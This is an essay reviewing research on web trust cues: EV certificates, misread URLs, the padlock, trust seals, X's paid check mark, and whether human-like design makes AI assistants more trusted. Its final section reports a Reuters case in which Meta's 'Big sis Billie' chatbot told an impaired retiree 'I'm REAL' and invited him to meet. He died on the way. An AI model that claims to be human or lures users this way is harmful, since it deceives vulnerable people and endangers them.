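Customers have to remember a picture to use a site-authentication image, whereas Extended Validation certificates were meant to show them directly which company they were dealing with. A website's certificate lets the browser confirm that it has reached the right domain. To get an ordinary one, the site's owner only has to prove control of the domain. For an Extended Validation certificate, the issuer also checks which legal entity is behind the site, which takes days or weeks and costs more. Browsers used to display that entity's legal name, and typically its country, beside the address. A fake PayPal site could get a padlock, but it was not supposed to be able to display the name "PayPal, Inc."

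The name was an imperfect signal of who owned the site. It did not guarantee that the company was honest, and it did not always match the brand customers knew. For example, the budgeting site Mint appeared under the name of its parent company, Intuit. One researcher got around the check by registering a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the payments company and obtaining a certificate for it.

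*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people used the name at all. For two weeks in January 2019, Google Chrome hid it from a random 1% of users of its standard release and kept showing it to another 1%. The data covered millions of users in each group. If people relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have filled in fewer forms or left sooner.

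The form submission rate was 43.49% without the name and 43.45% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.30 to +0.37 percentage points, so any effect on the average was probably tiny. The groups also showed no significant difference in how long they stayed on a page, how many files they downloaded, or how often they let Chrome fill in their card details.

Users who saw the company name opened the panel of site information behind the padlock much more often, on 0.25% of page loads compared with 0.02% for those who didn't. They may have been curious, but few did anything in the panel, so they may have clicked by accident because the name made the target larger. Thompson and colleagues also looked separately at the 20 most visited sites with these certificates. After correction for the number of tests, one site had significantly fewer visits per user without the name, 14.3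 compared with 18.6, though ordinary variation in how much people browse may have contributed.

The experiment only covered genuine sites with correct addresses, where carrying on was the right decision. This resembles an attack in which only the missing name gives the fake away. On a page that already looked suspicious, a missing name might have led someone to check the address more carefully. Chrome's measurements also couldn't detect subtler caution, such as typing a throwaway password.

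Thompson and colleagues then used surveys to test designs they could not easily try in the field. They showed people a screenshot of a login page and asked how comfortable they would feel logging in. None of the 14 variants made a significant difference. Five variants changed the country code beside the company's name, so that PayPal, for instance, appeared to be registered in Russia or Mexico. At most 8% of respondents to any version called the code strange. One of the few who noticed it wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." Two other variants showed an old and a new design from Apple's Safari browser, which had recently stopped showing the company name.

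### Misreading the address

The remaining seven variants tested different ways of emphasising the domain. In these, 1,180 people saw a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. That address belongs to tinyurl.com, because the registrable domain is at the end of the site's name and the domain's owner chooses everything before it. But 85% of respondents identified the site as Google, and only 13% correctly named it from the address.

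The familiar page must have contributed to this mistake, so Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested addresses without showing the pages in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*. They asked 94 people online to identify the site behind each of up to 20 addresses. They counted an answer as correct if it named the domain or its owner, or recognised the address as untrustworthy. Participants got 93% of the real addresses right, but only 40% of the disguised ones.

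| Disguise | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | A real address | 93% |
| Misspelt name | twittter.com | 70% |
| Familiar name after the slash | connection22.co/facebook.com | 40% |
| Familiar name at the start | bofa.com.sign-in.info | 31% |
| Very long name with a familiar start | facebook.com followed by many random letters and another domain | 26% |

People were fairly good at noticing a misspelt name but bad at noticing a correctly spelt name in the wrong part of a web address. The download address in the July 2026 Claude case began with a familiar name, so advice to recheck the address before downloading would help only people who know which part to read.

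Few people do, and those who don't are rarely aware of it. In a study by Reynolds and colleagues, 91 of 94 participants said it was mostly or very true that they knew how to read a web address. Only 15 consistently looked for the domain when identifying a site, and they had the highest median accuracy, 62.5%. Most of the others looked for the name of an organisation, which an attacker can put almost anywhere in the address. The study found no significant relationship between accuracy and general security habits. Displaying addresses as Chrome does, with the domain darker than the rest, increased correct answers only from 56% to 61%.

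People would probably do worse than this in ordinary browsing, where reading addresses is not their main task. But everyone saw the real addresses before the disguised ones, which may have affected their answers. Another phishing study, *Deceit and Deception*, found that even an odd address such as www-wellsfargo.com could be rated highly for authenticity when it fitted the content of the page.

If people pay little attention to the address of a page they are already reading, the genuine chatgpt.com domain may have reassured fewer victims of the attacks through AI platforms than the five-layer explanation implies, and the familiar layout may have reassured more. But in several of those attacks, a search ad displayed the domain before anyone clicked. These experiments did not test how people choose between search results, which is a different decision from whether to continue with a login.

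### How well do the experiments hold up?

In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, written before the bank study's formal presentation, Patrick (2007) liked the research but argued that it overestimated how often people ignore missing signs. University students made up 91% of the participants, who worked through formal task sheets in a Harvard classroom. The researchers had said they couldn't answer questions about the tasks. People in experiments tend to do what the researcher seems to want, which here was to finish the banking. The participants may also have trusted the university not to put their money at risk. And because the signs disappeared gradually, each step was only slightly riskier than the one before.

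Patrick also suspected that the study had lost its most cautious people. Three volunteers had refused to sign the consent form because they were worried about their banking data, and five said they had forgotten their login details, which may have been a polite excuse. Even if all eight would have used their own accounts and refused to log in without the picture, 23 of 33 people would still have logged in, or 70% instead of 92%.

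Participants may also have been more careful than usual because they knew that researchers were observing them and no bill would go unpaid if they stopped. A commenter on Patrick's page objected that a picture that stops only 8% of attacks could still be worth having because it costs a bank so little.

Role playing is a more general difficulty, and Schechter and colleagues measured its effect. People who played the doctor ignored significantly more signs than people who used their own accounts. At the warning page, 63% of the role players entered the password, compared with 36% of those using their own accounts. The later experiments with imitation banks put nobody's savings at risk, so they may have underestimated how careful people are. Some participants said they would have been more careful in real life, including one of Lee and Bauer's, who wrote that they would never have continued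 with their real bank.

The Chrome experiment avoids many of these problems. Its users weren't a student sample, and they were using their real accounts for their own purposes, without a researcher in the room or a sequence of increasingly obvious clues. It also used a browser that was current at the time, whereas the studies of 2006 and 2007 used Firefox 1.0.1 and Internet Explorer 6. But it didn't simulate an attack on a suspicious-looking site, and it tested only the company name. The bank study did simulate a convincing attack, though in an artificial setting. Both studies found very little reaction to a missing indicator, and together they are better evidence than either result alone.

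No one seems to have replicated the main experiments between 2024 and 2026. Recent work has looked at new indicators instead. In *Improving Mobile Security with Visual Trust Indicators for Smishing Detection*, Zare, Faklaris and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to evaluate icons that could help phone users judge whether a text message is a scam. Participants preferred familiar, colour-coded designs, but this doesn't show that anyone would notice if an icon were missing. The exact rates from 2007 therefore can't be assumed to apply to people using today's phones and browsers, let alone to people following instructions from an AI.

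## What do people think padlocks, seals and check marks mean?

Padlocks, seals and check marks can be accurate and still mislead people who take them as proof of something nobody checked. The padlock is well studied because Google's researchers spent years asking people what they thought it meant before Chrome dropped it in 2023.

### What the padlock proves

The padlock meant that strangers on the network couldn't read or alter what passed between the browser and the domain named in the address bar. It didn't certify anything about the people who ran the domain. *Why Johnny can't rely on anti-phishing educational interventions* (Fernando and Arachchilage, 2020) gives the example of a phishing address on the domain recovery-confrim-page.cf, with "facebook.com" later in the address. The address begins with "https", so a padlock beside it would have been accurate, because the victim's connection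 to that domain would have been private.

The padlock used to be better evidence that a site was honest. According to *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (Felt, Reeder and colleagues, 2016), valid certificates were once too difficult for typical phishing sites to get, so people who learned then that a padlock meant a legitimate site were roughly right. By 2016 malicious sites with certificates were no longer unusual, and by early 2021 the security firm PhishLabs found certificates in 82.7% of phishing attacks (cited by von Zezschwitz and colleagues).

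Suppose 95% of honest sites had a padlock by then (an invented number). The likelihood ratio for seeing one would have been 0.95 ÷ 0.827, or about 1.15, so a padlock would have been almost no evidence that a site was honest. A missing padlock would have been more informative. It would have cut the odds of honesty by a factor of about 3.5, because only 5% of honest sites would have lacked one, compared with 17.3% of phishing attacks. But all 63 participants in the 2007 bank study ignored its absence and entered their passwords.

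### What people read into it

In 2015 Felt and colleagues distributed a Chrome extension that asked volunteers about the symbol beside the address when they visited a website. Of the 1,329 people who answered, 733 had just seen the green lock of an encrypted site. When asked what it meant, 40% mentioned the connection, 36% mentioned security in general, and 34% named a technical protocol such as HTTPS (some answers fell into more than one group). Only about 3% wrongly said it meant that the site was trustworthy. The other 596 people had seen the white symbol that Chrome then used for unencrypted sites, and just 21% of them knew that it meant a lack of security.

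Felt and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what Chrome users as a whole understood about the lock, because 90% of the respondents were men and many had heard of the survey from technology news sites. The 36% who wrote about security in general may have meant the connection, the whole site, or both.

The 2022 survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues had much less favourable results. Besides the 11% who gave only the correct meaning, 59% gave it along with others, and 30% gave only other meanings. Just over half (51%) thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site, and 30% thought it meant the site respected their privacy.

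About 70% of people knew that the padlock certified an encrypted connection, but most of them believed it certified other things too. Teaching people about the encryption would therefore have corrected little, and they needed to learn that the padlock didn't certify those other things.

The gap between Felt's 3% and the later figures probably comes partly from the sample and partly from the method. Felt's volunteers answered in their own words. The later survey seems to have offered ready-made statements, and people often agree with claims they wouldn't have thought to make.

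Felt and colleagues also tested short texts beside the icon, with about 300 people for each version. With a green lock and the word "secure", 15% thought someone might try to put malware on their computer, and 12% thought someone might steal what they read and typed. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers out but doesn't stop a site from offering malware, so people who understood the lock should have chosen malware far more often than theft. Most people (65%) chose none of the listed dangers, though some of them may only have meant that a lock isn't a malware warning. The word "safe" was less reassuring than "secure", as 24% of the people who saw it thought someone might try to put malware on their computer.

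### Taking the padlock away

Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also tested what would happen if Chrome replaced the padlock. They asked people to imagine ordering plants from a web shop they had never visited and to judge whether it was safe. Some saw a padlock, some saw a "tune" icon like the one for a settings menu, and some saw no icon. Participants then read the browser's panel of site information, which covers the security of the connection.

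| Icon | Share who mentioned the padlock | Of those, share who would order | Of those, share who trusted the site after reading the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 44% mentioned that it was there | 89% | 94% |
| Tune icon | 23% mentioned that it was missing | 21% | 78% |
| No icon | 26% mentioned that it was missing | 17% | 78% |

Among people who didn't mention the padlock, 69% would have ordered when it was shown and 61% when there was no icon. Across all groups, about 78% would have ordered with the padlock and about 50% without any icon, which is a large effect for an icon that has no bearing on whether a shop will send the plants.

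The last column of the table gives less reason to hope that words will work where icons fail. The panel stated in words what the padlock had stood for. Most of the people who had worried about the missing padlock then trusted the shop, inferring too much from correct information.

An earlier screenshot study, *Through the Frosted Glass* (Renkema-Padmos and Baum, 2014), also found a large effect. It showed 3,001 people a picture of a login page on a phone and asked "Is this website secure?" After the researchers corrected for bots and careless respondents, 71% called the genuine Gmail page secure, compared with 38% for a plain copy at google-rnail.com, where "rn" imitates an "m". In a small follow-up, the researchers erased the lock from the genuine page, and its score fell to 48%, more than two-thirds of the way down to the fake's.

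Renkema-Padmos and Baum admit that they overlooked the lock when they designed the main study. Participants may therefore have spotted some of the fakes by looking at the lock rather than the address.

The follow-up had only 194 responses, and the researchers ran it separately instead of randomly assigning people to one of the two versions. The drop is too large for sampling error alone to explain, but a different mix of respondents could have contributed to it. The question also makes the result harder to interpret, because a page without a lock does have a less secure connection, so some of the people who answered "no" were right. In another follow-up, the genuine page with Bank of America's name in the address bar still scored 0.52, which suggests that about half the respondents either didn't read the name or didn't care about it.

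The padlock seems to have strongly influenced people who consulted it, but few people did so unless something made them think about security. The people looking at screenshots had to answer a question about security, and a small picture offers few other clues. The bank customers were trying to find the date of a statement, and none of them stopped when the padlock was missing. Even the plant buyers, whom the researchers had prompted to wonder about safety, mostly didn't mention the missing padlock, though the minority who did usually refused to order. A reader who wants to free up disk space is in much the same position as the bank customers.

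### Why Chrome retired it

Google announced the padlock's retirement on 2 May 2023, in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023) quotes the main reasons, which were that Google's research had found that few people understood exactly what the icon meant, and that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS and so displayed it too. Google's post called the misunderstanding "not harmless" and noted that organisations such as the FBI had to tell the public that the lock did not indicate a safe website.

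The post also described the lock as a remnant of a time when encryption was rare. According to a passage of the post reproduced by Chrome Unboxed, Internet Explorer once showed an alert to tell users that their connection was encrypted. Once nearly every site had encryption, a mark for it no longer set a site apart. Google had already said in 2018 that Chrome would move towards removing its positive security indicators, so that an unmarked page would be a secure one.

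The tune icon was due to replace the lock on computers in September 2023 and on Android later. On iPhones, Google planned to remove the lock without replacing it. Helme's *It's been a really long time coming* lists Google's reasons for choosing the tune icon, including that it does not imply "trustworthy" and that people can more easily see that it is clickable.

The surveys show that people read too much into the padlock, which supports Google's reason for replacing it, but they don't show that people examine a site more carefully without it. The change also made ordinary shops seem dangerous to people who had learned to look for the padlock, though this should fade as they get used to the new icon. New users benefit because they never learn to treat encryption as a sign that a site is trustworthy.

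### Padlock pictures inside web pages

Google could remove the padlock from Chrome's address bar, but it can't stop anyone from putting a picture of one on a web page. Such a picture isn't evidence that the page is secure, yet some participants in the 2006 phishing study by Dhamija and colleagues thought a padlock mattered more inside the page than in the browser's own frame. The lock in the frame was the more reliable one, because an attacker controls the page but not the frame.

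Honest companies helped to teach this mistake. In *Reinforcing bad behaviour*, Stebila (2010) examined the login pages of 125 popular websites in September 2009. Of these, 29 had a lock on the page or a similar picture in the small icon that browsers display near the address. About 5% of the sites displayed a lock on pages that weren't encrypted. Locks were most common on bank sites, 70% of which put one on the page.

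The genuine signs were often missing or confusing. Nineteen sites, including Facebook, encrypted the password when the user submitted it but not the login page itself, so a careful user who looked for the browser's padlock would have refused to log in. Another 16 sites sent users to a login page on a different domain from the one they had typed. The Royal Bank of Scotland, for example, sent customers from rbs.co.uk to rbsdigital.com. Only 5 of the 125 sites avoided every misleading practice that Stebila looked for.

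Stebila concludes that websites train people to ignore the indicators security experts tell them to check. He studied websites rather than people, so he did not measure this effect. But the explanation is plausible, because the usual advice would have made most of the popular web hard to use, and people who ignored it would almost never have come to harm.

The same confusion can arise on AI platforms that let users publish whole pages, because those users can put padlocks or "verified" badges in the pages themselves.

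### When bad sites want the seal most

A trust seal is a badge that a certifying organisation lets a website display, usually for a fee. The organisation may have checked something about the site first. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with seals were safer. Adverse selection is the tendency of an offer to attract the wrong customers, as when people in poor health are the most eager to buy insurance. Sites with something to hide may likewise be eager to buy a seal, and they will end up displaying one if the issuer doesn't screen them out.

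Edelman looked up SiteAdvisor's ratings for roughly half a million of the most visited websites. SiteAdvisor was a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software gave each web form a unique email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed downloads on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman then compared sites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, or its competitor BBBOnLine.

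| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A TRUSTe seal had a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a reader who understood this would have treated it as a mild warning. The BBBOnLine seal had a ratio of about 2.4, which Edelman attributes to stricter checks on applicants. But that figure depends on three bad sites, and the advantage wasn't statistically significant. When he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate for BBBOnLine went in the opposite direction, but that wasn't significant either. The finding about TRUSTe is much firmer. It held after he controlled for popularity and type of site, and it held among sites with downloads or forms, which have more ways to fail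 an automated test.

One of the certified sites, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts to people who completed partner offers. An email address given to the site received 485 messages a week. Maxmoolah's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses with other companies, and TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy policies and whether sites followed them. According to Edelman's comparison, the seal's rules didn't restrict how much email a site sent or whether its downloads contained spyware. A site could therefore meet the seal's requirements and still do what visitors thought the seal ruled out.

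TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every applicant that passed had to change something first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly called sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe said that two of four bad sites Edelman had named had left the programme and that another had appeared on its member list because of a database error.

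These objections don't remove the difference. Excluding all four sites would still leave 46 of 920 untrustworthy, or 5%, twice the rate for uncertified sites. Harsh ratings would have affected uncertified sites too, unless SiteAdvisor was especially hard on the kind of site that buys a seal. TRUSTe's complaint that SiteAdvisor measured something other than privacy is fair, but it implies that the seal covered less than a visitor might think. A stronger reason for caution is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

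Edelman suggests that sites can keep paying for a worthless seal for a long time because some users are slow to learn to ignore it. In his account, respectable companies joined first and gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit. TRUSTe's membership lists fit this explanation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. However, he had to apply recent ratings to old lists, so a site that was honest in 2000 but later became untrustworthy would count as untrustworthy throughout.

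### From verified identity to paid status

The blue check mark on Twitter (renamed X in 2023) used to identify the real account of a public figure, such as an actor or a journalist. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, the mark was suddenly available to anyone who paid for a subscription. Samyn and Rossetti (2026), in *Renting credibility*, an article for the European consumer organisation BEUC, point out that X changed the badge's meaning but not its appearance. People who had learned its old meaning had no visible reason to change their minds.

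A paid badge shows that somebody paid for it. The price would still discourage impostors if it were more than they could earn by looking genuine, but a subscription costs little compared with what a successful scam earns. Adverse selection is therefore a risk here too, though we would need a comparison like Edelman's to know whether subscribers are less honest than other users.

Even under the old rules, the mark did not necessarily make people believe what an account posted. In experiments by Vaidya and colleagues (2019), it had little effect on how credible people found tweets. A badge can still help scammers, because people also use it to judge who is posting. A reader might rely on it to pick out the real actor from ten accounts with the same name, and still reasonably doubt what the actor says about vaccines. Impersonation works by misleading people about identity. A reader who thinks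 a message comes from their bank's support team has made the mistake before they weigh the advice. The experiments took place before the mark went on sale, so they can't show whether people noticed the change.

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in its first penalty under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One of the three breaches was X's misleading paid check mark, according to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission found that the mark did not confirm who held an account and raised the risk of impersonation. *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from the Polish regulator UKE, explains that the law doesn't require platforms to verify their users. X broke it by suggesting a verification that had not happened. The same principle would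 apply to a chatbot platform that put a "verified" mark beside a name nobody had checked.

X, related companies and Musk himself challenged the decision at the EU's General Court in February 2026. heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* quotes X calling the appeal a "landmark case" that could set precedents for enforcement and fundamental rights. In July the Commission accepted a plan from X that concerns transparency obligations and researchers' access to data, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Samyn and Rossetti were still criticising the badge two weeks later. They want X to explain it better, but they see the way X's algorithm treats accounts with the badge as the greater danger.

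In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. It argued that the Commission had overreached by regulating American companies outside its jurisdiction (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine in court. A ruling on jurisdiction could leave open whether the check mark deceived anyone.

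## Do avatars, names and a human manner make an AI more trusted?

An avatar or a first name is even weaker evidence of whether to trust an AI than a paid check mark. But if people respond to a human-like assistant as they would to a person, its manner could make its instructions more persuasive without making them safer. The best way to test this is to change how an AI presents itself while keeping its answers the same.

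Much of the research is less strict than that. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) combined 62 studies with 18,878 people and found a moderate positive correlation between trust and the human-like features of robots and software agents. The effects were stronger for agents without a physical body, such as chatbots, than for robots. *Talking body* summarises two earlier meta-analyses, one of robots and one of service agents including chatbots, that also found positive effects on trust. Gupta and Chauhan's *Bridging the trust gap* (2026), a meta-analysis of 40 publications on chatbots, found that people who saw a chatbot as more human also trusted it more, particularly in Eastern cultures.

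Gupta and Chauhan analyzed correlation coefficients, which don't show causation. A person who finds a chatbot useful may come to see it as both more human and more trustworthy, whatever avatar it has.

### Why surveys and experiments disagree

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, found a strong correlation but no significant experimental effect in the same data. They randomly assigned 1,256 people to one of eight versions of a chatbot they built to recommend an investment. Each version had a picture of a computer or a photo of a person, the name "bot#156" or "David", and a machine-like or friendly way of writing. Participants followed on-screen prompts through the conversation, then rated their cognitive trust (competence and reliability) and affective trust (warmth and goodwill).

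The friendly style, the photo and the human name had no significant effect on either kind of trust, alone or in combination. The friendly style raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photo raised them by 0.20, a borderline result, and the name by less than 0.01. When the chatbot still wrote like a machine, a photo and a human name did not make it seem more human.

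Yet people who found the chatbot more human trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that human-like design raises trust by making the chatbot seem more human. But they randomised only the design. People who like chatbots in general might rate any version as both more human and more trustworthy.

The two results are compatible even if the correlation is entirely causal. Because the photo made so little difference to how human the chatbot seemed, it would then have raised affective trust by only about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale, which an experiment of this size would usually miss. The photo may therefore have had a slight effect on trust, but a large one is unlikely.

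Some experiments report very large effects. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, 80 people rated medical chatbots whose appearance was more or less human. Appearance explained about 90% of the variation in trust that remained after accounting for other factors and stable differences between people. But each person rated every version, so they could see what had changed and may have guessed what the researchers expected. People outside a laboratory rarely see the same advice from three chatbots that look different.

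*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found mixed results in four experiments that varied human-like qualities. Several of these qualities had no significant effect on trust, or had one only under certain conditions. The studies it covers on this topic averaged 197 participants, too few to show whether there is a modest effect.

### A voice and the word "I"

Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 adults in the United States put 20 set questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated language model. Everyone read the same answers apart from the opening words, which were either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". About half also heard a synthetic female voice speak the answers.

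The numbers in the table are coefficients from the statistical models, where zero means no effect.

| What people rated | Effect of adding a voice | Effect of "I" instead of "the system" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer | Higher (0.10) | None overall; higher for medication (0.05), lower for careers (−0.04) |
| Risk if the answer were wrong | Not significant (−0.03) | None overall; lower for medication (−0.05), higher for careers (0.05) |
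| Whether they would check the answer elsewhere | Not significant (−0.03) | Not significant (−0.03) |
| Overall trustworthiness of the system | Not significant | Not significant |

The voice had a small effect on accuracy ratings. It works out to a 38% chance that a typical participant would call an answer "completely accurate" with the voice, and a 33% chance without it. The effect is also less certain than reported. Cohn and colleagues give a standard error of 0.004 for it but 0.03 for the voice's effect on perceived risk, even though the same people rated both. If the error were about 0.03, the voice's effect on accuracy ratings would still be significant, but the effects of "I" on those ratings would be much less certain.

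People who heard the voice thought more highly of the answers but were no less willing to check them. Of the four measures, the question about checking comes closest to measuring reliance, though people only said what they would do. The risk question is harder to interpret as a measure of trust because it was about how bad an error would be rather than how likely.

Cohn and colleagues also found that people who saw the system as more human rated it as more trustworthy. But their score for human-likeness included a rating from "incompetent" to "competent", so the questionnaire created part of that relationship.

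### Warmth, competence and integrity

A single trust score can hide differences between several judgments. Researchers often separate ability (whether an adviser is competent), integrity (whether it is honest and principled) and benevolence (whether it has the user's interests at heart). Perceived warmth is closest to benevolence. Someone about to run a command needs the adviser to know what the command does and to describe it honestly, and a kind manner is not evidence of either.

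Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, measured the three judgments separately. They had 270 US Reddit users install a browser extension that showed an "AI Assistant" panel on a post about COVID-19 vaccines. For some people the panel only summarised the post, while for others it also listed topics and checked facts. About half the participants also saw a short rationale for the output. The researchers prepared all the text in advance, so everyone with the same version read the same words.

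The table gives standardised coefficients. Doubling one gives roughly the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

| Judgment of the assistant | Three functions instead of one | Rationale instead of none |
|---|---|---|
| Has several functions | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Intelligent | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Like a person | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ability | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Integrity | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Benevolence | 0.04 | 0.15 |

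Only the first figure, 0.40, was significant after correction for the 12 comparisons. The effect of the extra functions on perceived intelligence and the effect of the rationale on benevolence would have been significant only without that correction. With 270 people, the experiment would often have missed a difference of less than about a third of a standard deviation, so it can't rule out modest effects.

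90% of people correctly reported whether the assistant had one function or more, so the display didn't fail because they overlooked it. They inferred little about the assistant beyond its number of functions.

After accounting for perceived intelligence, Mao and colleagues found that people who saw the assistant as more like a person also rated it as more benevolent (0.34). Seeing it as more like a person was almost unrelated to how people rated its integrity (0.07) or ability (0.02). These are correlations from a single survey, but they suggest that a human manner is more likely to convince people that an assistant cares about them than that it is right.

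*Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* also reports an experiment that separates warmth from human-likeness. Average trust was 3.40 for robots made to seem warm and 2.90 for the others, while making the robots more human-like had no significant effect. Warmth may also suit some designs better than others. The systematic review describes a study in which warmth produced more trust than competence for a human-like chatbot, but less for a machine-like one.

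### Trust in a live conversation

Ratings of prepared answers may miss what happens when people talk with a chatbot. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a human emoji, a first name such as Alex, a warm, informal style and a varying response speed, and it asked follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and a factual tone. The answers differed from chat to chat, so this experiment isolates presentation less well than the one with a voice, but it measured behaviour as well as opinions.

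The human touches raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change how competent or intelligent it seemed. Participants then played a game with real incentives, in which they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. The amounts entrusted to the most and least human versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations.

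Entrusting points in a game is very different from following an instruction. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues caution that people might respond differently when they want medical or financial advice. They did the work at Google, which sells chatbots and has an interest in whether human-like ones are harmful.

The average may hide differences between countries. In Brazil people reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, while in Japan one of the human-like versions reduced trust. The Japanese result is hard to reconcile with Gupta and Chauhan's finding of a stronger link in Eastern cultures. But each version had only about 100 people per country, and the researchers made 108 comparisons across countries, versions and outcomes. About five of these would look significant by chance alone, so the national results are better treated as leads for further research.

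### Why give an assistant a human manner?

In an earlier study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76% of 1,100 people in ten countries said after talking to a chatbot that they would prefer AI to be more human-like. In the later experiment, people also wrote more to the most human version, by 0.25 standard deviations, although the chatbot wrote more too, which may have prompted longer replies. *Automated social presence in artificial agents* (Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues, 2026) combined 165 studies with 54,917 people. The feeling of being with a social being was strongly associated with customers' satisfaction, engagement and loyalty, and less strongly with their psychological well-being. The effects were weaker in emotional and long-term encounters.

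Some of the qualities that make a chatbot seem human also make it easier to use. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked what had made a chatbot seem human or not, 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether it understood their perspective, and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul. Removing everything that seems human would therefore make an assistant worse. A more persuasive manner can also be used for good. For example, Cohn and colleagues suggest that a voice might help patients keep to a treatment plan.

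A human manner may also create unwarranted trust. Gulati and Oliver argue that conversation can lead users to believe a chatbot "knows" or "cares", when it only produces statistically plausible replies. Engagement isn't always a benefit either, because a company can profit from long conversations that do the user no good. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) studied chatbots with different personalities and found that participants trusted automation more after using one than before. It warns that human-like design fosters misplaced trust.

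But a rise in trust isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may have learned that the chatbot worked well. To show that a human manner misleads people, an experiment has to vary the quality of the answers and check whether the manner makes people accept more wrong answers without accepting more right ones. The experiments with a voice, an investment adviser and a Reddit assistant didn't make that comparison.

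### The provider's own name

None of the larger experiments above varied the name or logo of the company behind the assistant, although attackers borrowed those cues when they published on real AI platforms. Avatars may matter less on those platforms, since many companies seem reluctant to give their chatbots human faces, as Gulati and Oliver observe.

The direct evidence is thin. For example, in Ahmadianmanzary and Ouhbi's *Exploring the Influence of User Interface on User Trust in Generative AI*, nine master's students used ChatGPT and three invented tools with different avatars and fonts. A hidden operator passed on ChatGPT's replies, so all the text came from the same source. Of the seven students with usable results, six named ChatGPT among the most trustworthy tools, and some said this was because it was famous or widely used. One student noticed no difference between the three invented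 tools.

According to the study, the avatar influences trust more than any other part of the interface. But students gave the tool with a friendly avatar an average trustworthiness rating of 3.7 out of 5, and the one with a mechanical avatar 3.9. A sample of seven people is too small to establish which avatar is better or that a famous name increases trust, though the students' remarks make the idea about names worth testing.

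### A chatbot that claimed to be real

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues instructed their chatbot not to pretend to be human, so their experiment couldn't show what happens when one does. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation by Horwitz (2025), describes such a case, involving Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, and "Big sis Billie", a Facebook Messenger chatbot whose persona Facebook's owner, Meta, had created itself. Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked him a dementia screening.

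The chatbot sent him romantic messages and proposed that they meet. When he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It gave him an address, "123 Main Street, Apartment 404 NYC", and a door code. His family tried to keep him at home, but on the evening of 25 March 2025 he left to catch a train to New York. He fell near a car park at Rutgers University, injured his head and neck, and died on 28 March after three days on life support.

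A Facebook notice at the top of Wongbandue's conversation said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type below the chatbot's name, Billie. A blue check mark, which Meta says signals that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the profile picture. The profile really was Meta's own, but the mark was easy to read as confirmation that Billie was a real person. The messages also appeared in the same inbox as Wongbandue's chats with family and friends. Alison Lee, a former researcher at Meta, told Reuters that this placement makes chatbots seem more human.

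Wongbandue's case is strong evidence that accurate labels can fail to correct a dangerous belief, though one case can't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show how much the check mark or the picture contributed, because the chatbot also flattered him, sent him an invitation and lied to him directly. His daughter said he would probably have been deterred if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real.

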